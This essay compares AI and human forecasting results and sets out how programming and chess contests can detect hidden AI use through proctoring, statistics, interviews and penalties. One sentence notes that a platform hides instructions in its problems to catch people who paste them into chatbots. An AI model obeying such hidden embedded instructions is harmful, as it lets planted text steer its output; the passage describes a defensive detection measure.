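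The summer results were noisier. If the Pros again answered about 100 questions, Wilson's p-value implies a standard deviation of more than 30 points, and detecting a one-point gap would take around 8,000 questions. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is consistent with a wider range of true gaps. For example, a true Pro lead of six points would fit the summer data but not the spring data.

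To show that two teams are equally good, a tester has to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If Metaculus had set a margin of five points, the spring interval would have fallen inside it, but the summer one would not have. A five-point difference could matter a great deal to a trader who makes thousands of bets, though it may well be unimportant to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

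### Cup placings and the number of questions answered

Bots have climbed steadily in the Metaculus Cup rankings. *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) quotes a press report that a bot from the company Mantic came eighth of 549 entrants in summer 2025, up from 25th for the best bot in the previous Cup. Mantic finished fourth in the autumn. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from another company, Preseen, came third.

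On 20 August, while the summer 2026 Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. The best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that one could have erased that lead. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks bots are now close to top human forecasters but compares their Cup placings to exhibition results.

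Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons between AI and people, urged similar caution about the summer 2025 result. The Cup had only 60 questions, and most entrants were amateurs. Each headline also reports the result of whichever bot did best, and the more bots enter, the more likely one is to place high by luck. The leading humans benefit from the same effect, since they come from a much larger group.

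Rank also depends on how many questions an entrant answers, because Metaculus adds up the scores. In the spring comparison with the Pros, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, the fifth-best average among the 20 leading people and bots. It answered only 71 of the 99 questions, so its total put it 15th. SynapseSeer averaged 18.2 points but answered every question and came 13th.

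Metaculus ranks entrants by total score because an entrant can get a high average by luck on a handful of questions. In the full spring bot tournament, futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five but came 41st, having answered 51 of 297 questions. A late entrant starts at zero, which is an average peer score, so Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes late entrants as starting in the middle of the table.

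Adding up scores is sensible for a contest between bots, but in the Cup it favours an entrant that can keep forecasting without breaks. A bot that is slightly better than average on every question will outscore a much better human who answers only a fifth of them.

A large number of casual entrants can also make a bot look better than it is. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, which had 1,130 human entrants, so it was in the top 3%. But only 54 people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and compared with them, 33rd place was below the middle. A headline about a top 3% finish would be true but would mislead most readers.

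### ForecastBench's parity finding

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses far more questions than Metaculus's comparison but relies on old human forecasts. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's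 system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

These p-values have the same weakness as Metaculus's, because failing to find a difference doesn't establish equality. The institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially and says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The comparison rests on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, finds that 39 superforecasters each forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. AI systems had answered up to 3,076 resolved market questions, none of which were among those 57.

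ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. Both beat the market by a similar amount, but on different questions and two years apart. The comparison would be biased if markets were easier to beat on some kinds of question than on others. Dominus found that this was true for the average entrant, but that correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' score.

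Scores published on different dates are not comparable either. ForecastBench uses the average difficulty of the current questions to convert the adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better. As the questions became harder, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, which was above the superforecasters' index for that month but below their April figure.

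#### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that copying this price would score about 71 on the index in August 2026, which is respectable. Of 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. After correcting for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price significantly without the correction, and leaving it out is fair in their case because other people had singled them out beforehand.

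Seeing the market price greatly improves a model's score. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price on identical questions. They typically scored 51.5 without it, little better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still less than they would have scored by copying the price. A good score on market questions may therefore reflect the traders' skill more than the model's. The superforecasters saw prices too, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison between them and Cassi, but the comparison measures how much each adds to a forecast that other people have already made.

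#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 baseline understates what superforecasters can do. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is good. The paper also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a climate database.

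Metaculus's comparison avoids most of these problems because its Pros are current, discuss the questions and answer the same ones as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited it as evidence that people still led "by a large margin", which was a fair description of the results up to 2025. The spring score of −1.25, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed that margin.

The two tests have different weaknesses, but both now indicate that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Neither side has a proven lead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes slightly further, saying that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" reasonably well, subject to the uncertainty described above, but the case for "beat" rests mainly on Cup placings. The Forecasting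 Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December.

### People who consult AI

All these comparisons treat one side as human. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Professional forecasters on Metaculus also use language models, and Good Judgment says it has brought AI into its work but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients.

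This use seems to be largely open, and there is little sign that forecasters regard it as cheating. But a Cup leaderboard doesn't show whether someone forecast unaided, asked a chatbot to summarise the news, or entered the chatbot's probability unchanged. All three are included in the human baseline, though only the last is plainly an undeclared AI entry.

AI help can improve people's forecasting accuracy a good deal. In an experiment by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 991 people answered forecasting questions with an AI assistant. Those who could consult GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate than a comparison group with an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo helped both when it was instructed to follow good forecasting practice and when it was instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The participants were not elite forecasters,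 who may gain less because they already do much of what the assistant suggests. But GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and current ones could help more.

A gain of that size could reverse the result of a contest. Suppose unaided people average a Brier score of 0.20, AI help lowers it by a quarter to 0.15, and a bot working alone scores 0.16. The bot beats unaided people by 0.04 but loses to people with AI help by 0.01. If half the field secretly uses AI, the human average is 0.175, and the bot's lead over unaided people appears to be 0.015 instead of 0.04.

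| Share of people using AI | Average human Brier score | Bot's score | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.16 | Bot leads by 0.040 |
| Half | 0.175 | 0.16 | Bot leads by 0.015 |
| All | 0.150 | 0.16 | People lead by 0.010 |

Hidden AI help will usually make bots look weaker compared with people, as undeclared entries do in programming standings. It can also make bots look stronger if people adopt a bad forecast they would have avoided alone. Because peer scores on each question add up to zero, unaided people lose points when others start using AI, even if their own forecasts are as good as before.

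The near-tie in 2026 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The bots may have caught up with human skill, or both teams may have relied on similar models, with the Pros adding a little. The first must explain much of the result, because bots without any human help went from 20 points behind to about level, and AI help for the Pros would have made it harder to catch up. But we can't tell from the results how well the Pros would have done without AI, or whether they improved on their AI tools' forecasts.

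### What a clean comparison would require

A psychologist may want to know whether AI forecasts better than an unaided person. An organisation that buys forecasts is more likely to ask whether adding a person to an AI system makes the forecasts more accurate. A single contest could answer both by randomly assigning skilled forecasters to work with or without AI, and having AI systems answer the same forecasting questions alone.

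It would be hard to make sure that the group without AI didn't use it. Pros work from home over three days, and even an ordinary web search may put an AI-written answer at the top. The tester could bring people into a supervised room and give them and the bots the same news articles. That would be a fair test of judgement, but it would remove what de Neufville considers AI's main advantage, which is that it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question. Letting each side do its own research would be closer to real use, but the test would then rely on the unaided forecasters' honesty.

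All groups should forecast at the same time, without seeing one another's answers. The tester should show market prices either to everyone or to nobody, and report the score that copying those prices would have received. Bot makers should register their systems beforehand and leave them unchanged, so that the result applies to an identifiable system. Before seeing any scores, the tester should also decide the smallest gap between groups that would matter.

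The number of questions is the hardest requirement to meet. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes varied questions and later works out the answers, which could supply thousands. The researchers' company, FutureSearch, also makes AI forecasters, so someone independent should check a sample of the questions. Having people answer them would still be expensive, because ten Pros spending only 20 minutes each per question would need almost 8,700 hours in total to answer 2,600 questions.

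Many of those questions would also depend on the same events. A single ceasefire may decide all ten questions about a war, so they provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If questions come in groups of m and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many questions as if they were all unrelated. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, the tester needs twice as many, or about 5,200.

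A tester who only wanted to rule out a five-point gap could do so with a few hundred questions, which an ordinary season could supply. But the result would apply only to questions that resolve quickly. Human and AI judgement may differ most on questions about the next decade, and those would take ten years to score.

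## Designing a contest that expects AI entrants

A test that compares people working with and without AI needs careful planning before anyone enters. So does an ordinary contest, if some entrants are likely to use AI secretly. The organiser has seven decisions to make, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. State what the contest should measure.
2. Choose the divisions.
3. Decide what entrants must disclose and which records they must keep.
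4. Decide which rounds are worth supervising.
5. Check a random sample of entrants as well as suspects.
6. Set the penalties and the appeals procedure.
7. Publish the numbers of checks, removals and reversals.

Chess offers the longest experience with several of these decisions, because computers have been able to beat the world's best players since the 1990s.

### Purpose, divisions and disclosure

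A contest that helps a university choose students has to measure what the students can do alone, so hidden AI help spoils the result. A contest for employers who want people to direct AI agents can allow everything, as ISUCON did. An organiser who wants to measure both abilities needs two rankings.

Organisers who expect AI entrants usually run a human-only division and an open one. AtCoder said in July 2026 that it was considering this for its long contests. Some security contests go further and remove people altogether. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes events, such as one at DEF CON, where teams submit agents that find and repair software flaws by themselves. According to the paper, the richest teams' advantage is acceptable there because the aim is to build the best system. In an open division for individuals, the same advantage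 would be a nuisance, and the organiser may want to cap spending.

Entrants in the human-only division can confirm in one line that they used only the permitted tools. Entrants in the open division can name their models, describe what the models did and estimate the cost. The rules should also list the records that entrants must keep until appeals are over, such as saved versions of a program, original photo files or drafts of a text.

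No contest appears to have measured whether a separate AI division reduces hidden AI use. The case for one rests mainly on incentives.

### When hiding AI pays

Let G be what someone gains from a hidden AI entry that nobody detects, d the chance of detection, L the loss if caught, and V the value of entering openly instead. Hiding AI pays when

G(1 − d) − dL > V

If the gain is $5,000, the chance of detection is 10%, and there is no open division (so V is zero), hiding is unprofitable only when the penalty costs the cheat more than $45,000. Few contests could impose a penalty close to that. The table gives the required penalty in other cases.

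| Chance of detection | No open division | Open entry worth $2,000 | Open entry worth $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| 30% | $11,700 | $5,000 | None needed |
| 50% | $5,000 | $1,000 | None needed |

An attractive open division can therefore do more than a harsher penalty when detection is weak. But it will not tempt someone who needs to pass as a good unaided programmer, because an AI prize is worth little to that person. To deter them, the organiser has to raise the chance of detection or reduce the gain from cheating. A contestant told Pan and colleagues that employers encourage cheating by relying on a single leaderboard, and wanted employers to consider supervised projects and other evidence too.

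A heavy penalty also puts honest entrants at risk. If a check wrongly flags 1% of them and the penalty is $45,000, each faces an expected loss of $450. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a mathematical model of disclosure rules on content platforms, assumes that a detector is equally accurate on human and AI work. If such a detector were right 90% of the time, it would wrongly flag one human work in ten, which is too many to justify automatic penalties.

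The formula describes temptation and does not predict how many people will cheat. Many contestants follow a rule that they could profitably break.

### Supervision in online chess

Chess.com, the largest chess site, used to supervise some players in prize events over Zoom. Since September 2025 it has required everyone in most of these events to use its own monitoring program, Proctor. Staff can watch a player through two cameras, listen to the room, and see the player's screen and running programs.

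According to *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, the company closed half as many titled players' accounts for cheating in prize events as before. The company closed six accounts for violations seen through the software, mostly impersonation or help from another person in the room. The video was clear enough that nobody needed to analyse the moves.

These are the company's figures for its own product over a short period. Fewer closures could also mean that some cheats had learned to avoid the cameras. Still, the drop is encouraging, and a recording is much easier to judge than a suspicious result.

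Supervision on this scale is hard to justify for a weekly practice round. It makes more sense for rounds that award money or places in a final. Supervised results can also help show who has learned from AI, as Yao argues.

### Comparing a player's moves with a computer's

The international chess federation, FIDE, uses statistics to judge whether someone played too much like a computer. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes the method Regan developed for this. A player rated about 2,100 normally chooses the move a computer ranks first about half the time. Over 100 moves, that is like tossing a coin 100 times, so 50 matches would be typical and 70 would be very unusual.

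Regan's quick screening scores every player on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Honest players score above 70 about once in 30,000 tries. But FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three such scores should occur by luck each year. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 in Regan's screening while winning only 4 points out of 9.

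A high score can therefore justify a full test, which takes hours per game and accounts for how obvious the best move was in each position. The test often shows that the player faced unusually easy choices. Its output is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player exceeded expectations.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating at a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 in person, and the player must then prove otherwise. The in-person threshold is higher because cheating is much rarer there. Regan estimates that about one player in 50 cheats online and one in 10,000 in person.

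A threshold of 4.25 would wrongly flag about one honest person in a group of 100,000 players, whether they play online or in person. The online group would include 2,000 cheats, and if the threshold caught half of them, nearly everyone flagged would be guilty. But the in-person group would include only ten, so if it caught five, one flagged player in six would be innocent. A threshold of 5.00 would wrongly flag only about one person in 3.5 million.

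FIDE accepts a z-score of 2.50 if there is other evidence. About six honest players in 1,000 would exceed that by luck, so the other evidence has to be good. *FIDE Bans Dutch Teenager After Phone Found Hidden In Sock* describes a player who had a phone in his sock, refused to unlock it and had a z-score above 2.50. Together, these three facts make a much stronger case than the score alone.

#### Estimating cheating without accusing anyone

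Statistics can also be used to estimate how common cheating is. *Chess.com Fair Play Report* simulated games from Titled Tuesday, a weekly online event for titled players, and counted how many players should overperform by luck. The number of additional players who overperformed in the real results suggested that cheaters were almost always less than 2% of the field. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, Regan reports reproducing the findings of Chess.com's earlier report on upset wins.

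A programming platform could simulate its rounds in the same way. The simulation would underestimate AI use if cheaters had already inflated their ratings, because their results would no longer look surprising. The analyses of upsets avoided this problem by using FIDE ratings instead of the site's own.

Overperformance is a poor way to choose suspects. According to *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, 674 players overperformed at least once in a year, and Chess.com closed the accounts of 3.6% of them (about 24 people) for cheating in the event. It also closed the accounts of 0.7% of the 3,666 players who never overperformed (about 26 people). An organiser who investigated only overperformers would therefore have missed about half the known cheats.

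### What programming contests can borrow

Pan and colleagues propose that programming contests adopt practices from chess, including real-time checks, reports from other contestants and comparisons with in-person results. They based these proposals on interviews and the analogy with chess, and did not test them.

Regan's chess method transfers only partly to programming contests. Pan and colleagues think its logic transfers well because Codeforces also uses Elo-style ratings, which show how well someone should do. But the method also compares a player's moves with a computer's choices. A chess game provides dozens of moves to compare, while a programming round has only a few problems, each with many valid solutions.

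Real-time checks are most useful for deciding where staff should look. One platform already hides instructions in its problems to catch people who paste them into a chatbot, much as ICML did with papers. Interrupting a suspect during a round is riskier. Chess.com used to pull overperforming players into video calls during breaks, but stopped because the calls could disturb someone having the best tournament of their life. On Lichess, another chess site, a player who had just drawn with a strong grandmaster recounts being told of a "random" screening and feeling accused. Organisers who want players to believe that a screening is random should choose whom to screen before the round starts.

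Organizers can easily compare finalists' online and in-person results, because the ICPC and IOI already ask finalists to declare their online ratings. If the gap is large, organizers should talk to the contestant rather than impose a penalty. Under its rules, FIDE dismisses complaints based only on a player performing above their rating.

#### Reports and public accusations

Other contestants can report cases that software misses, but the volume of reports is enormous. Chess.com received 1,043,289 reports in June 2026 and closed 148,623 accounts, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). That is about seven reports per closure, though several may concern the same player.

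Volunteers who maintain a database of suspected Codeforces cheats told Pan and colleagues about a cluster of false accusations. The volunteers had treated one common line of C++ as a sign of AI. They later removed the labels, and they now ask a second person to confirm each case.

Contestants need a private way to report suspicions. Former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik instead spent two years posting statistics about named online players. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records that one of them, David Navara, reported panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. A majority of the disciplinary panel found that Kramnik had made reckless accusations using an unvalidated method. The panel banned him for two years, with the second year suspended. Its chairman disagreed with the finding about accusations, arguing that publishing statistics about someone is not the same as accusing them. *Chess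 federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (Brown, 2026) reports that Kramnik said he would appeal.

#### Asking people to explain their work

No contest appears to have tried the "audit lottery" that a contestant suggested to Pan and colleagues. The closest recent evidence comes from universities. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) used an AI system to question 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel about their own programs, in 546 sittings. Students' average oral scores correlated with their overall grades at 0.47, about as strongly as their grades from three other programming courses did. The quality of their code was not related to their overall grades.

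This suggests that oral questions can recover information about ability that finished code no longer provides, but it does not show how many AI users the questions would catch. The system assessed authorship separately, and those findings were only advisory.

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report from a workshop for computing teachers, calls live questioning robust because students have to answer in person. The most consistent objection was that it is hard to scale. One workshop idea was to have students modify their own program during the conversation, which would be harder to rehearse than one of STOC's videos.

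### Penalties, appeals and published counts

A ban has little effect on someone who can open another account. Checking identities before a prize round would make a ban harder to evade. Pan and colleagues suggest publishing a range of penalties, from temporary suspension to a permanent ban, with anonymous summaries of the evidence. In-person chess shows how severe penalties can be. FIDE revoked Kirill Shevchenko's grandmaster title and banned him for three years, and his own appeal led to stronger penalties, according to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case*.

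Appeals should be heard by people who did not make the original decision. Chess.com reviewed about 28,000 appeals in the first three months of 2025 and granted about 56 (0.2%), according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The company had closed about 314,000 accounts, 85% of them without human review. The low success rate may mean that the company makes few mistakes, but it also judges its own appeals, and players have little to argue against because it keeps its methods secret. It says it accepts a few false positives to catch more cheats.

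Organisers should publish how many people they checked, how they chose them, how many they removed and why, and how many removals they reversed. If they publish only the number of removals, readers can't tell whether an increase came from more cheating or better checks. Chess.com's monthly figures also include the rating points it returns to players, 46 million in June 2026. An organiser who removes a cheat should similarly recalculate everyone else's results.

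### A plan for 2,000 entrants

Suppose an organiser wants to find the people best at solving new programming problems without AI, and to compare AI systems with them. The contest has 2,000 online entrants and an in-person final for 50. The rates and prices in this example are invented.

Two hundred people choose the open division and 1,800 choose the human-only division. Both divisions get the same problems. The online rounds pay nothing, and all the human-only prize money is awarded at the final, which reduces the gain from cheating at home.

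In the first round, 90 of the 1,800 entrants secretly use AI, and 60 of them reach the top 200. They mostly displace honest entrants who would have finished between 141st and 200th and had little chance of reaching the final. If the organiser had invited the top 50 directly to the final, AI users could, in the worst case, have taken all 50 places.

The top 200 then solve new problems at home under two cameras, or at a local centre. Supervision stops 54 of the 60 from using AI, but the other six evade it and finish in the top 50.

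Before confirming the finalists, an examiner asks each of the 50 to explain a solution and change it. In this example, 80% of AI users and 2% of honest people fail. Anyone who fails is interviewed again by two new examiners, and the organiser removes only those who fail both times. The second interview catches 80% of the AI users who reach it, but 20% of the honest people also fail, because someone who was too nervous the first time may be nervous again. On average, this removes about four of the six AI users and 0.2 honest people. About two AI users still reach the final, where they can't use AI.

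The organiser also interviews 100 of the 1,800, chosen by lot beforehand. About six fail the first interview, of whom four used AI and two did not. The prevalence formula for imperfect checks estimates AI use at (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 5%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be between almost zero and 14%. Interviewing 400 people would narrow the range to roughly 2% to 9% and cost about $8,000 more.

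Random checks alone would hardly deter anyone here. A cheat has a 5.6% chance of being drawn and, if drawn, a 64% chance of failing both interviews, so the chance of detection is under 4%. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many entrants cheat.

Together, the two sets of interviews would wrongly remove about one honest person every two contests, so appeals should consider new evidence, such as a supervised session on a similar problem.

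| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 87 hours at $50 | $4,300 |
| Camera supervision | 30 staff hours at $50, plus $10 of software for each of 200 people | $3,500 |
| Local centres | 30 people at $50 | $1,500 |
| AI tests | Three systems, ten runs each | $2,000 |
| Travel and lodging for the final | 50 people at $1,200 | $60,000 |
| Hall and staff for the final | Fixed price | $15,000 |
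| Total | $43 per entrant | $86,300 |

The interviews account for only about 5% of the budget, so an organiser who can afford an in-person final can probably also pay to check who gets into it.

#### What the organiser could claim

The final would show who did best among 50 people working without AI on that day's problems. The organiser could not claim that these were the best 50 of the 1,800, because a few AI users got through and some honest people lost places.

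For the comparison with AI, the organiser would choose three systems beforehand, run each ten times on the final's problems within the human time limit, and publish all 30 results. The organiser would hide the human solutions from the systems, as Metaculus hid its professionals' forecasts from bots. The organiser could then say, for example, that a system beat the median finalist in eight of ten runs. Repeated runs show how consistent the system is on these problems, but not how it would do on others. The result also would not support a claim about programmers in general.

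The open division would show what people can do with AI. To measure how much AI helps, the organiser could randomly assign entrants who were willing to join either division, as ICML did with reviewers. If entrants chose their own division, the open and human-only scores could not be compared directly for this purpose.

### Objections to the plan

Cameras, microphones and screen monitoring are intrusive, especially for school students competing from their bedrooms. Chess.com records all audio and video in its supervised events. An organiser could limit recording to the round that decides the finalists, delete the files when the appeals end, and let anyone who refuses cameras compete at a local centre. Entrants there could leave their phones outside, which would avoid disputes over searching them.

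An in-person final excludes people who can't get a visa, leave a job or find someone to look after a relative. Paying for travel solves only part of this. Universities or libraries in several countries could host the final at the same time, though each site would need trained staff and the organiser would have to keep the problems secret across time zones. A finalist who can't reach any site could compete under cameras, with a note in the results that the supervision was different.

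Supervision can also fail people with disabilities. JosephReidNZ, in *The Chess Roller Coaster*, says Chess.com questioned some of his puzzle results and offered to restore his account if he recorded himself solving puzzles, which he couldn't do because of his cerebral palsy. The company later reinstated him without explaining why, but hid him from the leaderboards. This is only his account, but it shows why a contest needs more than one way for people to prove their ability. An organiser could let people answer questions in writing or take extra time, and approve screen readers and dictation software before the contest. Some of these tools use AI, so the rules should distinguish help with reading or typing from help with solving the problem.

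Many contests have no budget for these measures. Chess.com has a fair-play team of about 30, while volunteers run many programming and writing contests. A small contest could interview only its provisional winners, which would take a few evenings. It could also offer smaller prizes or publish no ranking, and accept that its results are weak evidence of who worked without AI.
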